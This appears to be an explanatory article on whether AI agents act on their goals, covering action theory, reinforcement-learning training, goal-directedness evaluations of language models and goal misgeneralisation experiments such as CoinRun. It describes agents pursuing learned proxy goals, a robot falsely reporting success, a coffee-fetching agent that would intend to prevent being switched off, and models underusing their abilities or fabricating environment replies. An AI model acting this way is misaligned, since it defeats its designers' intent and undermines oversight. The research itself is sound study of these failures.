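# Whether an AI agent's actions follow its goals, and how the link can fail

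## What it means for an AI agent's actions to follow its goals

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again, usually in pursuit of a goal. Examples include household robots and language models that use software tools to search the web, run code or book travel. An agent's actions can fail to follow from its goal, although people who build and use agents tend to assume that they do. The failure can occur at several points, each needing a different remedy.

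When the owner of a household robot asks it to fetch the blue cup, several steps connect the request to the result. The *designers' goal* is what the people who build or instruct the robot want it to achieve, in this case that the owner gets the blue cup. The *learned goal* is the outcome that training has led the robot to pursue, which may be different. To pursue that goal, the robot chooses what to do next, such as reaching for the second shelf, and this choice is its *intention*. It then outputs motor commands, which are the *emitted action*. Its motors and gripper are *actuators*, which turn the commands into movement, and what then physically happens is the *executed action*. Cameras and touch sensors provide feedback, on which the robot's next choice depends. A language-model agent has the same steps but different parts. Its emitted action may be a line of text that calls a software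 tool, the tool is the actuator, and the executed action is what the tool does, such as deleting a file or buying a ticket.

Each link can fail while the others work. If the cup was beside the sink in every home where the robot trained, the robot may have learned to fetch whatever is beside the sink, and in this kitchen it brings back a jar. Researchers call the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new surroundings *goal misgeneralisation*. A robot with the right goal may still choose the wrong step, such as searching the bedroom after its camera has shown the cup in the kitchen. Or it may choose the right step and write out a plan to reach left, but issue a command that swings the arm right. The *knowing-doing gap* is the share of cases in which an agent identifies the right action but takes another. Even when the command is correct, a wet cup may slip out of the gripper as it closes. And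 a faulty touch sensor may register a cup that has already fallen, so the robot drives back with an empty gripper and reports success.

Most of these failures look the same to someone on the sofa, since no blue cup arrives, but they need very different repairs. For example, adding a rubber pad to the gripper will not help a robot that is looking for jars instead of cups.

The phrase "intended goals" has two meanings in discussions of such failures. It can refer to the goals the designers intended the agent to have, or to the goals the agent itself intends to bring about. The robot with the jar achieved its own goal but not the designers', because everything it did served the outcome it was steering towards. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a robot has learned to put used cups in the dishwasher, but as it drives off with the blue cup, it catches a wheel on the carpet and tips the cup into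 its owner's lap. The owner now has the cup, but the robot has failed at what it was trying to do. A success rate based on delivered cups would count the jar as a failure and the spill as a success. In neither case would it measure *coupling*, the dependence of an agent's actions on its goals and intentions, such that a different goal or intention would have produced a different action. The actions of the robot with the jar are tightly coupled to its goal, although the designers intended it to have a different one.

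### The vocabulary of training

Engineers usually train an agent's behaviour instead of writing it by hand. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and run a training program that changes those numbers to improve the outputs. The resulting function is the agent's *policy*. It takes the agent's observation *o* and assigns each available action *a* a probability, written π(a | o). With the cup straight ahead, the robot's policy might assign 0.90 to moving forward, 0.07 to turning left and 0.03 to turning right. Some systems always take the most probable action. Others choose at random according to the probabilities, so they would occasionally turn right.

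In reinforcement learning, the training program computes a *reward*, a number that scores what the agent did, such as 1 if the cup arrives and 0 if it does not. The program then changes the policy so that actions that preceded high reward become more probable. Nothing in this procedure copies the reward into the robot as a goal. The robot ends up with a policy that earned reward in the kitchens where it trained, and more than one goal may fit its behavior there equally well. Those goals would lead to different behavior only under *distribution shift*, when people use the agent in situations that differ from those in its training.

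A language model's basic actions are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its policy takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer or take an action. The same policy produces both the reasoning and the action, token by token. Because the reasoning comes first, it can influence the action, but experiments are needed to test whether it does in a given case.

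### Acting on an intention

Philosophers have long studied a version of this problem. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over when one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widely accepted answer is the causal theory of action, whose contemporary form Donald Davidson pioneered in the 1960s. Davidson held that a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it explain an action, but only if they caused it. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry wants a haircut and goes to Gus the barber. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus has one. Either desire would make sense of the trip, so if he went only for the haircut, something has to distinguish the two. Davidson's proposal is that only the desire for a haircut caused the trip.

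The same problem arises with the robot that trained among cups beside sinks. The goals "fetch the cup" and "fetch what stands beside the sink" both fit everything it did in training, and a claim about which goal it pursues is a claim about which one causes its actions.

Later versions of the theory place an intention between the desire and the movement. Michael Bratman argued that desires do not settle what a person will do. For example, a person can want clean teeth and know that a dentist cleans teeth, but stay at home until she intends to go.

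Davidson saw that being caused by the right want and belief is not enough to make something intentional. He described a climber who holds another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hand opens, though he never chose to let go. In a second example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. Philosophers call these *deviant causal chains*. In terms of the robot's chain, the climber's breaks between the mental state and the emitted action, so he never acts at all, while the gunman's breaks later, between the shot and the result, because his enemy dies in a way he didn't plan.

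The climber's case could also happen with a robot. Suppose a robot has decided to set a cup down, and the planning calculation takes up so much computing time that the program controlling the gripper stalls and the gripper opens. The cup lands where the robot would have put it, so an observer who watched through a camera and checked whether the task succeeded would notice nothing wrong.

Harry Frankfurt concluded in 1978 that causal theorists were wrong to look at what happens before a movement to decide whether it is an action. In the passages Di Nucci quotes in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Frankfurt holds that a movement is an action if the agent guides it while it happens, whatever came before. Behaviour is purposive, in his sense, when it would be adjusted to compensate for anything that would throw it off course, even if no adjustment is ever made. A driver coasting downhill may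 be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the wheel, but he still guides the car because he is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and able to. The climber was not guiding his hand. Di Nucci argues that the examples of the climber and the pigs are persuasive only because the agent lacks control in both, so no account of action based solely on causal history can be complete.

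Several causal theorists answer that an intention can keep steering a movement after starting it, which would bring guidance inside the causal theory. Another answer is more relevant to AI agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop attribute the fault in deviant chains to a lack of sensitivity, meaning that different mental states would not have led to correspondingly different movements. The climber's nerves would have opened his hand in much the same way if he had meant to lower the man gently. Markus Schlosser, who wrote the notes, finds no standard solution to cases like the climber's, but sensitivity is close to what engineers can test, and it is nearly the definition of coupling.

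A machine can have either sensitivity or guidance without the other. A robot arm that computes its whole trajectory in advance and then runs it without feedback is sensitive to its goal, since another goal would have produced another trajectory, but it will miss the cup if someone nudges it. A gripper that tightens by reflex whenever an object starts to slip makes compensating adjustments, but it makes them for the jar as readily as for the cup, whichever one the goal specifies. Frankfurt allowed for the second case by separating movements that the agent guides from movements that some mechanism within it guides. An engineer testing whether a robot acts on its intentions therefore needs two experiments, one that changes the goal and one that disturbs the movement halfway.

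### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a failure

Changing the goal requires knowing what it is, which is hard to measure. If an observer infers the robot's goal only from what it does, then a robot that drops a cup must have had the goal of dropping it, and no action can ever fail to follow a goal. For any policy, one can write a scoring rule that gives 1 to exactly the behaviour the policy produces and 0 to everything else, and the policy is optimal under that rule. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a related objection to identifying agents by what they actually do. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to reduce the flow.

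So to show that an action departed from a goal, we need evidence of the goal other than that action. How much evidence we need depends partly on what we think goals are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* contrasts two positions. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that it is appropriate to ascribe goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to ascribing them to AI. Realists require internal states that represent the goal, and on their view it is far from obvious that artificial systems qualify. The dispute has a limited effect on measurement, because even an instrumentalist can be wrong about a robot's goal. Ascribing a goal to the robot yields a prediction about what it will do in the next kitchen, and that prediction can fail.

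The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own report, which a person can obtain by asking it what it is doing or by reading its chain of thought. Human beings are not wholly reliable when they explain their own actions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which participants gave reasons for their conduct that could not have been the reasons they acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found serious faults in the methods. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their actions by interpreting themselves instead of looking inward, and that they often get it right. A language model has learned from human writing, which is full of plausible explanations, so it can presumably produce a fitting reason for an action whatever caused it.

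Researchers can avoid relying on the robot's report by examining its internal activations, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes between input and output. They can train a *probe*, a second and much simpler program, to read from these numbers whether the robot's target is on the left or the right. Because the probe doesn't use the robot's output, its reading can differ from that output, which is necessary for studying failed actions. But activations may carry information that the policy never uses when it chooses an action. The probe, like the robot, also learns from examples, so if the cup was beside the sink in all of them, a probe meant to detect cups may actually detect sinks.

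Watching an agent in other situations reveals more about its goal. Moving the cup to a high shelf, for example, separates the two goals that led to the same behaviour in training. The usual mistake is to confuse a lack of ability with a different goal. A robot that comes back from a dark kitchen with nothing may have been unable to see. Also, no finite number of tests can rule out every other possible goal.

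In an intervention, the experimenter deliberately changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. She can hand the owner the blue cup while the robot is on its way and see whether the robot turns back. She can also rewrite a line of the chain of thought, or alter the activations that a probe has identified, and see whether the action changes. These last two interventions can show whether a report or an activation helps cause the action, which she can't learn from reading alone. But the change may have effects she didn't intend.

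### Formal definitions of agent and intention

Two definitions are based on interventions. In one, Kenton and colleagues propose, roughly, that an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

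Their worked example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right therefore yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left yields it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change *q* to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It should also go left if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that *p* = 0.25, because choosing left is then the best way to end up on the right. A mouse that switches in both cases is responding to the consequences of its choices. The ice also illustrates the gap between the action an agent emits and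 the action that is executed. Under the original conditions, a mouse that makes the better choice still slides the opposite way in a quarter of trials, so a single trial is weak evidence of how good the choice was.

The experiment can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

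This definition excludes many finished AI systems, because a system can adapt to a change only if it can learn of it. A thermostat wired to a heater will not adjust if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent, although the thermostat together with the engineers who would have redesigned it is one. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies from reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training, and only retraining would change its response to a world that works differently, so the agent is generally the training process rather than the policy it produces. Much of a household robot's apparent purpose may therefore come from training that ended at the factory.

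*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in the same causal language. In the first and simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she would not water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to set the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still have one if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he foresaw that the fire would destroy it. The definition covers means as well as ends, so a robot sent for coffee intends to acquire the beans and operate the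 espresso machine. If someone might switch it off before the coffee arrives, it also intends to prevent that.

The full definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π′ that it could have followed:

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with the outcomes *Y* held at the values π would have given them]

*U* is the agent's utility, a number for how good the agent considers the result, and E is the average over possible results, weighted by their probability. If the alternative would do at least as well as π once it was guaranteed the outcomes *Y*, then the agent chose π to obtain *Y*. *Y* must also contain nothing superfluous. Suppose someone gives to charity to help people, look generous and save tax, and also ends up on a mailing list. If no single reason would be enough, *Y* has to include all three, but it leaves out the mailing list because that wasn't a reason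 for giving.

Every part of this definition refers to the world as the agent represents it. Ward and colleagues use an example from philosophy. A nephew is driving to murder his uncle when nerves make him lose control of the car, and he runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew wanted his uncle's death and caused it, but he did not intend it, because in his picture of the world the pedestrian and the uncle were different people.

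Nobody can yet read such a picture directly from an AI system, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which checks whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply it to other researchers' results from CoinRun, a video game where the player should collect a coin. An agent that had trained only with the coin at the far end of the level kept running to the end when experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for running. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course.

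Ward and colleagues ran similar trials on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When told to make the user say "banana", the model hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, it insisted on calling for emergency help, then recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. These single exchanges illustrate the test but don't show how often the model would respond the same way. They also make GPT-4 look more like an agent than the frozen policies Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Its weights are frozen too, but it can respond to changes in the world that are described in its prompt, and Ward and colleagues base their argument on this. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a graded "intention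 quotient", rather than a yes-or-no verdict, for judging after an accident how far a system's behaviour was intentional.

One trial with GPT-4 was harder to interpret. The model translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it refused once he was certain to know anyway. Ward and colleagues give two readings. The model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named the explosive. If so, it resembles the nephew and the test is wrong. Or it recognised the subject from the start, and naming the explosive changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, it may have intended to teach him. The replies alone can't show which reading is right, but activations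 from the first translation might, if a probe could detect whether the model had registered the subject of the text.

Ward and colleagues show that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own beliefs if the agent picks the best policy under every intervention and switches only when switching brings strictly more utility. The first condition sets a deeper limit on the test because it rules out any agent whose actions do not follow its intentions. Suppose the household robot intends its owner to have the blue cup and registers that she already has it, but drives to the kitchen anyway because its commands do not track its decisions. An experimenter who relied on the behavioural test would mistake this failure of action for a different goal and conclude that the robot never intended to deliver the cup. She would need the robot's reports or its activations to find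 the mistake.

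## Why training ties actions to goals, and where it does not

A neural network with random weights has no goals, and its outputs are noise. If the household robot later turns left because its goal is to get the blue cup, training made its actions depend on that goal. The two main ways to train an agent are rewarding it and having it imitate people. Neither method includes a rule that the agent must act on its intentions, but both can produce agents that do.

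### What a reward changes

The simplest way to train a policy on rewards is the policy-gradient update, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. The robot observes *o*, emits an action *a* and receives a reward *R*. The training program then changes the network's weights, written θ:

θ ← θ + α · *R* · ∇ log π(*a* | *o*)

The last term lists one number per weight, giving the direction to move the weights to make *a* more probable after *o*. The step size α sets how far they move. A reward of 1 moves them in that direction, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. Engineers usually subtract an average from *R* first, so that worse-than-average attempts become less probable.

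Suppose the robot stands at the kitchen door and its policy has two adjustable scores, one for turning left and one for turning right. The scores start equal, so each turn has a probability of 0.50. The robot turns right, finds the cup and receives a reward of 1. With α = 1, the update adds 0.5 to the score for right and subtracts 0.5 from the score for left, which raises the probability of turning right to 0.73. The probability would have risen by the same amount if the robot had meant to turn left but turned right by mistake.

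No term in the update refers to an intention. The network may well contain one, as a pattern of activations somewhere between the camera and the motor command. If so, the update changes that pattern only to the extent that doing so changes the probability of the action the agent took.

A written plan is slightly different because writing it is itself an action. The probability that the robot writes plan *p* and then does *a* is π(*p* | *o*) × π(*a* | *o*, *p*), and a high reward raises both factors. So if the robot writes "the cup is on the left", turns right and finds the cup, it becomes more likely to write the same false sentence next time, and more likely to turn right after writing it. Whether such mismatches persist over thousands of further attempts depends on whether they reduce the robot's reward.

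If the robot can see the cup from the hall but not from the door where it has to turn, and it carries only its written note from one place to the other, training favours following the note. The cup is on the left half the time, so a robot that turns the way its accurate note directs will always find it, while one that ignores the note will find it half the time. But if the cup stays in view at the door, a robot can ignore its note, look at the cup and do just as well, so training favours neither robot.

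Even when the note matters, the reward does not require its words to have their normal meanings. A robot that writes "left" for every cup on the right, and turns right whenever it reads "left", earns the full reward. Its turns depend completely on its notes, but a person who takes the notes literally will predict every turn wrongly.

Training therefore selects for coupling only where it affected reward. Goal misgeneralisation has a similar origin. Coupling can still appear where nothing rewarded it. A robot uses the same weights in every home, so if it needed its notes in most homes during training, it will probably follow them in the rest. But that depends on how the network generalises, and the training update does not guarantee it.

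### What human text adds

Language models are first trained to imitate human writing. For each token in a human-written text, the training program changes the weights to raise log π(token | text so far). This is the policy-gradient update with the author's token as the action and a reward of 1, whatever that token is.

In human writing, people mostly do what they have just said they will do. A programmer who writes the comment "sort the list by date" usually puts sorting code underneath it. A model that predicts such text well must assign a high probability to the matching action after a stated plan. Training on human text also teaches the model the ordinary meanings of the words in the plan, so a model trained first on such text is unlikely to develop the robot's inverted code unless later training rewards it.

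The model also learns from text in which actions don't match plans. Diaries contain many resolutions that the writer never kept, and old programs contain many comments about code that has since been rewritten. The model predicts best when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text, so if 95 in 100 plans of some kind lead to the matching act, the ideal predictor gives matching acts a probability of 0.95 and everything else 0.05.

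Another difficulty is that most human writing describes acts instead of performing them. In a novel, the sentence "she deleted the file" is enough to delete the file. If an agent writes that sentence instead of a tool call, it has followed its plan the way a character would, but the file is still there. Human text contains few examples of long reasoning followed by a correctly formatted tool call, so engineers usually supply examples and then train with rewards, which brings back the conditions described in the previous section.

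### The argument from competence

One could accept all of this and still expect any capable agent's actions to follow its goals closely. A robot that fetches a cup, a jar or a newspaper on request, in homes it has never visited, can't be running a fixed routine, because the tasks vary too much for anything to work except doing what the goal requires.

Part of this argument can be proved. Suppose an agent could receive either of two requests in the same situation, and no action satisfies both. Let its success rates be *s*₁ and *s*₂. Under the first request, the agent has probability *s*₁ of taking an action that satisfies that request. Under the second, it has probability at most 1 − *s*₂ of taking one of those same actions, because each would be a failure. Changing the request must therefore change the probability of taking one of those actions by at least *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 1. If the agent succeeds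 95% of the time at both requests, the change is at least 0.90.

This proof is evidence for coupling, but it doesn't cover everything the argument depends on. It doesn't apply to steps the two tasks share, such as driving to the kitchen to fetch either the cup or the jar. It also establishes nothing if the two success rates add up to less than 1.

More importantly, the proof is about the request, not the agent's intention. Competence requires the effects to suit the task, but it doesn't require one explicit intention to produce them. One robot might identify the cup as its target and use that target to guide its movements until it has gripped the cup. Another might have learned many thousands of separate associations between requests, camera images and movements, with no single place in its network that holds the target. The two could do equally well on any test that resembles their training.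 If an experimenter found the first robot's target and changed it to "jar", the robot would change course, but she would find no such target to change in the second. Either robot might also write an accurate plan that doesn't affect what it does, if the request causes the plan and the movement separately.

A system can also stay competent because of its past training after it has stopped adapting, as with the frozen policies that Kenton and colleagues decline to call agents. A successful habit alone doesn't show how much the system could still adjust.

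An agent's competence is good evidence that its actions depend on what people ask of it, at least where different requests call for different actions. It is much weaker evidence that the agent's actions depend on its written plan, or on any particular activation a probe can read.

### When the executed action differs from the emitted one

In the example so far, the robot's wheels have moved as commanded. If a motor is faulty, what the robot learns depends on whether the training program records the action the robot commanded or the one that took place.

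Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out the consequences for several common algorithms. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, a reward R(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one more function:

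P_A(*a* | π, *s*) = the probability that *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent's policy is π

In a robot that works properly, P_A(*a* | π, *s*) = π(*a* | *s*). If the steering motor is wired backwards, then P_A(left | π, *s*) = π(right | *s*). P_A can also describe the effects of worn or damaged motors, and errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit on smaller hardware.

In this example, with invented numbers and no discounting, the robot gets 10 points for reaching the cup. It can drive around a puddle or through it. Driving through saves time worth 1 point, but water gets into the steering, and at the next fork the robot turns away from the cup in 80% of attempts, whatever the command. Going around earns 10 points, while going through earns an average of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.

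*Q-learning*, one of the best-known algorithms, keeps a table with a value for every action in every state and moves its entries towards this equation:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ · (the highest Q(*s*′, *a*′) among the next actions *a*′)

The table records the actions that took place. Whenever the wet robot happens to turn towards the cup, it earns 10, so the table gives that turn a value of 10. The equation does not include P_A and assumes that the best next action will be available. The puddle therefore gets a value of 1 + 10 = 11 and the detour a value of 10, so the robot drives through the puddle every time and averages 3. Langlois and Everitt prove that if Q-learning keeps trying every action in every state, it settles on the values that would be correct for a robot with no fault.

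*Sarsa* is a related algorithm that uses the value of one particular next action instead of the highest value. With a faulty motor, the action the policy chooses may differ from the one that takes place. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the chosen action, which is to turn towards the cup, so it also arrives at 11 and drives through. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that took place, so it arrives at 3 and goes around. *Evolution strategies*, which try whole policies and keep those that earn the most in total, compare 3 with 10 and go around as well.

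Empirical Sarsa adapts only to faults that will affect later steps. Suppose the steering is already backwards and the cup is on the right. All three table-based algorithms correctly learn that moving right is worth 10, so the robot commands "right", rolls left, and never learns to compensate. Evolution strategies do learn to compensate, because a policy that commands "left" gets more reward.

Langlois and Everitt ran these four algorithms on a version of *Whisky-Gold*, a grid game by Jan Leike and colleagues. The agent can collect a small reward by passing over a bottle of whisky, but afterwards its moves are often random. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa headed for the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies moved away from it. Leike's group had seen a similar split between Q-learning and Sarsa, and suspected that it came from whether an algorithm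 learns about the policy it is following. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its current policy and still goes for the whisky.

Recording the emitted action often solves the problem. The table then holds the value of the *command* to turn towards the cup, which is 2 for a wet robot, and Q-learning avoids the puddle. This works if the fault depends only on the current state and the action the policy chooses there. The choice of which action to record also matters for policy-gradient updates. If the steering is backwards and the log records executed actions, every success is credited to "right", so the program makes the robot more likely to emit the one command that fails. The robot learns to emit "left" if the log records emitted commands instead. A similar error could affect a language-model agent if a program repairs its badly formatted tool calls before running them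 and the training log keeps only the repaired version.

The proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate value in a table for each state and action. Neural networks estimate these values instead, so the actions of a robot trained with a large network might follow its goals less closely than the theorems imply.

### Measuring how far language models use their abilities

A language model's equipment can be in perfect order and the model may still not do as well as it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as

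GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

where each result is an average. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, a model could manage 17 cm by using everything it can do, and it actually builds 16.5 cm, then its score is 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1, provided it makes the most of them.

How well a model would do if it fully used its abilities is hard to measure, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from smaller tasks. In one experiment, the model had to choose two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and stack them into the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error of around 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues then simulated, 10,000 times, an agent that made errors like those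 in the separate test and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Three other tasks involved splitting the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the first, the model only had to name the best split. In the second, it also had to build the towers while the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted the model with text from Wikipedia. In the third, it also had to measure the blocks first. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks from three to five.

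Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. They consistently took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but lost that advantage when they also had to choose which towers to build. The models kept roughly the same ranking across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Results for this test were reported only for that model.

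Everitt and colleagues tested whether longer conversations caused the decline, since models often do worse as the text they have to handle grows. They led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better that way than when they had to manage the whole task, so length was not the main cause.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, too close to 1 for the data to establish that they fell short of it. *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the results, gives second-hand figures of above 95% for both and above 70% for GPT-4. One commenter there objects that the test is nearly saturated, so it can't show whether later models are more goal-directed, and adds that it works only for tasks that divide cleanly into parts. The results also leave out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up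 the environment's replies.

A low score doesn't show that a model's actions failed to follow its intentions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be doing exactly what it intended. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) scores whether an agent achieved the user's goal separately from whether it followed its own stated plan.

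Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern an earlier measure, which is based on how well the assumption that an agent is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. For example, a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it runs behaves optimally for reaching the black hole, even if it runs at random. They accept that correcting for ability could in theory deal with such cases. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Wanting to win a tennis match and wanting to win it by a wide margin are different goals, but most of what a player does fits both. Similarly, a model that measures each block once does badly at "build the tallest tower" but may do very well at "build a fairly tall tower quickly". The score is still meaningful,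 because the experimenters fixed the goal when they chose how to score the tower, but it can't show which goal the model had.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, navigate square mazes presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

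They then trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze from its activations, and the probes classified around 70% of squares correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. This alone is not strong evidence that the model acts on its map, because even more of its moves were optimal in the real maze, about 87% if one averages their results over the maze sizes. The moves that were wrong in the real maze are more informative. Of these, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some would match by chance, though, since there are only four possible moves.

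The probes could also recover part of a plan. They correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time after it had finished reasoning, and 42% of the time before it started. They predicted the first five moves better before the reasoning than after it, but even then were right only 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

To test whether the map causes the moves, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations from a maze in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. That map may be one of several copies, or a by-product of whatever computation chooses the move.

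## When an agent learns a different goal from the one intended

In the mazes that Arghal and colleagues built, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes went out of its way to pick up a useless key. Those moves were errors if the model's only goal was to reach the target square, but they made sense if it had also learned to collect keys. Whenever an agent competently does something its designers did not want, the same question arises of whether it made an error or learned a different goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent pursues a different outcome from the one intended, even though its designers rewarded the right one throughout training.

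### How correct training can leave the goal open

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Alice teaches an AI assistant to book flights by showing it which ones she chose in the past. The assistant scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night (1 if it does, 0 if not):

score = *w*₁ · cost + *w*₂ · stops + *w*₃ · night

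Alice's weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three. In the first example, she chose a non-stop night flight that cost 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. In the second, she chose a non-stop night flight at 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop daytime flight at 7. The assistant searches for weights that predict both choices and happens to settle on 1, −5 and 2. These weights do predict both choices, but they describe someone who likes paying more and flying at night.

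Alice made no mistake in her teaching. Each list contained only one non-stop flight and she took it, so the examples show little beyond her dislike of stops. Suppose the next list has two non-stop flights, one by day for 3 and one by night for 9. They score −3 and −12 under Alice's weights but 3 and 11 under the assistant's, so it books the night flight. The assistant's action follows its learned goal perfectly, but that goal differs from Alice's, so a more reliable booking tool would only make her more likely to end up on the wrong flight.

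Goal misgeneralisation in trained networks happens in the same way. Pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward in training, the network learns one of them, and it later meets a situation where the two lead to different actions. Which goal it learns depends partly on chance, such as the random weights it starts with, and partly on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training method to settle on some solutions rather than others.

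Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the unwanted goal a *proxy* and expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the designers' goal or that give feedback more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They add that training has to be varied enough to teach general skills, because otherwise the agent memorises sequences of moves and simply fails in a new place.

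### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, the video game to which Ward and colleagues later applied their test of intention. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that scores. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, which covered 100,000 levels and 200 million time steps, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The experimenters then put it in random places that the agent could reach.

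The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see coins would miss them. Their agent missed somewhat fewer, so the coin may have had a slight effect on it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that it collected most of its coins by accident.

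Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed at random. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last 20% of each level went on to collect coins anywhere. The network could evidently learn the designers' goal, but the original training had never required it to.

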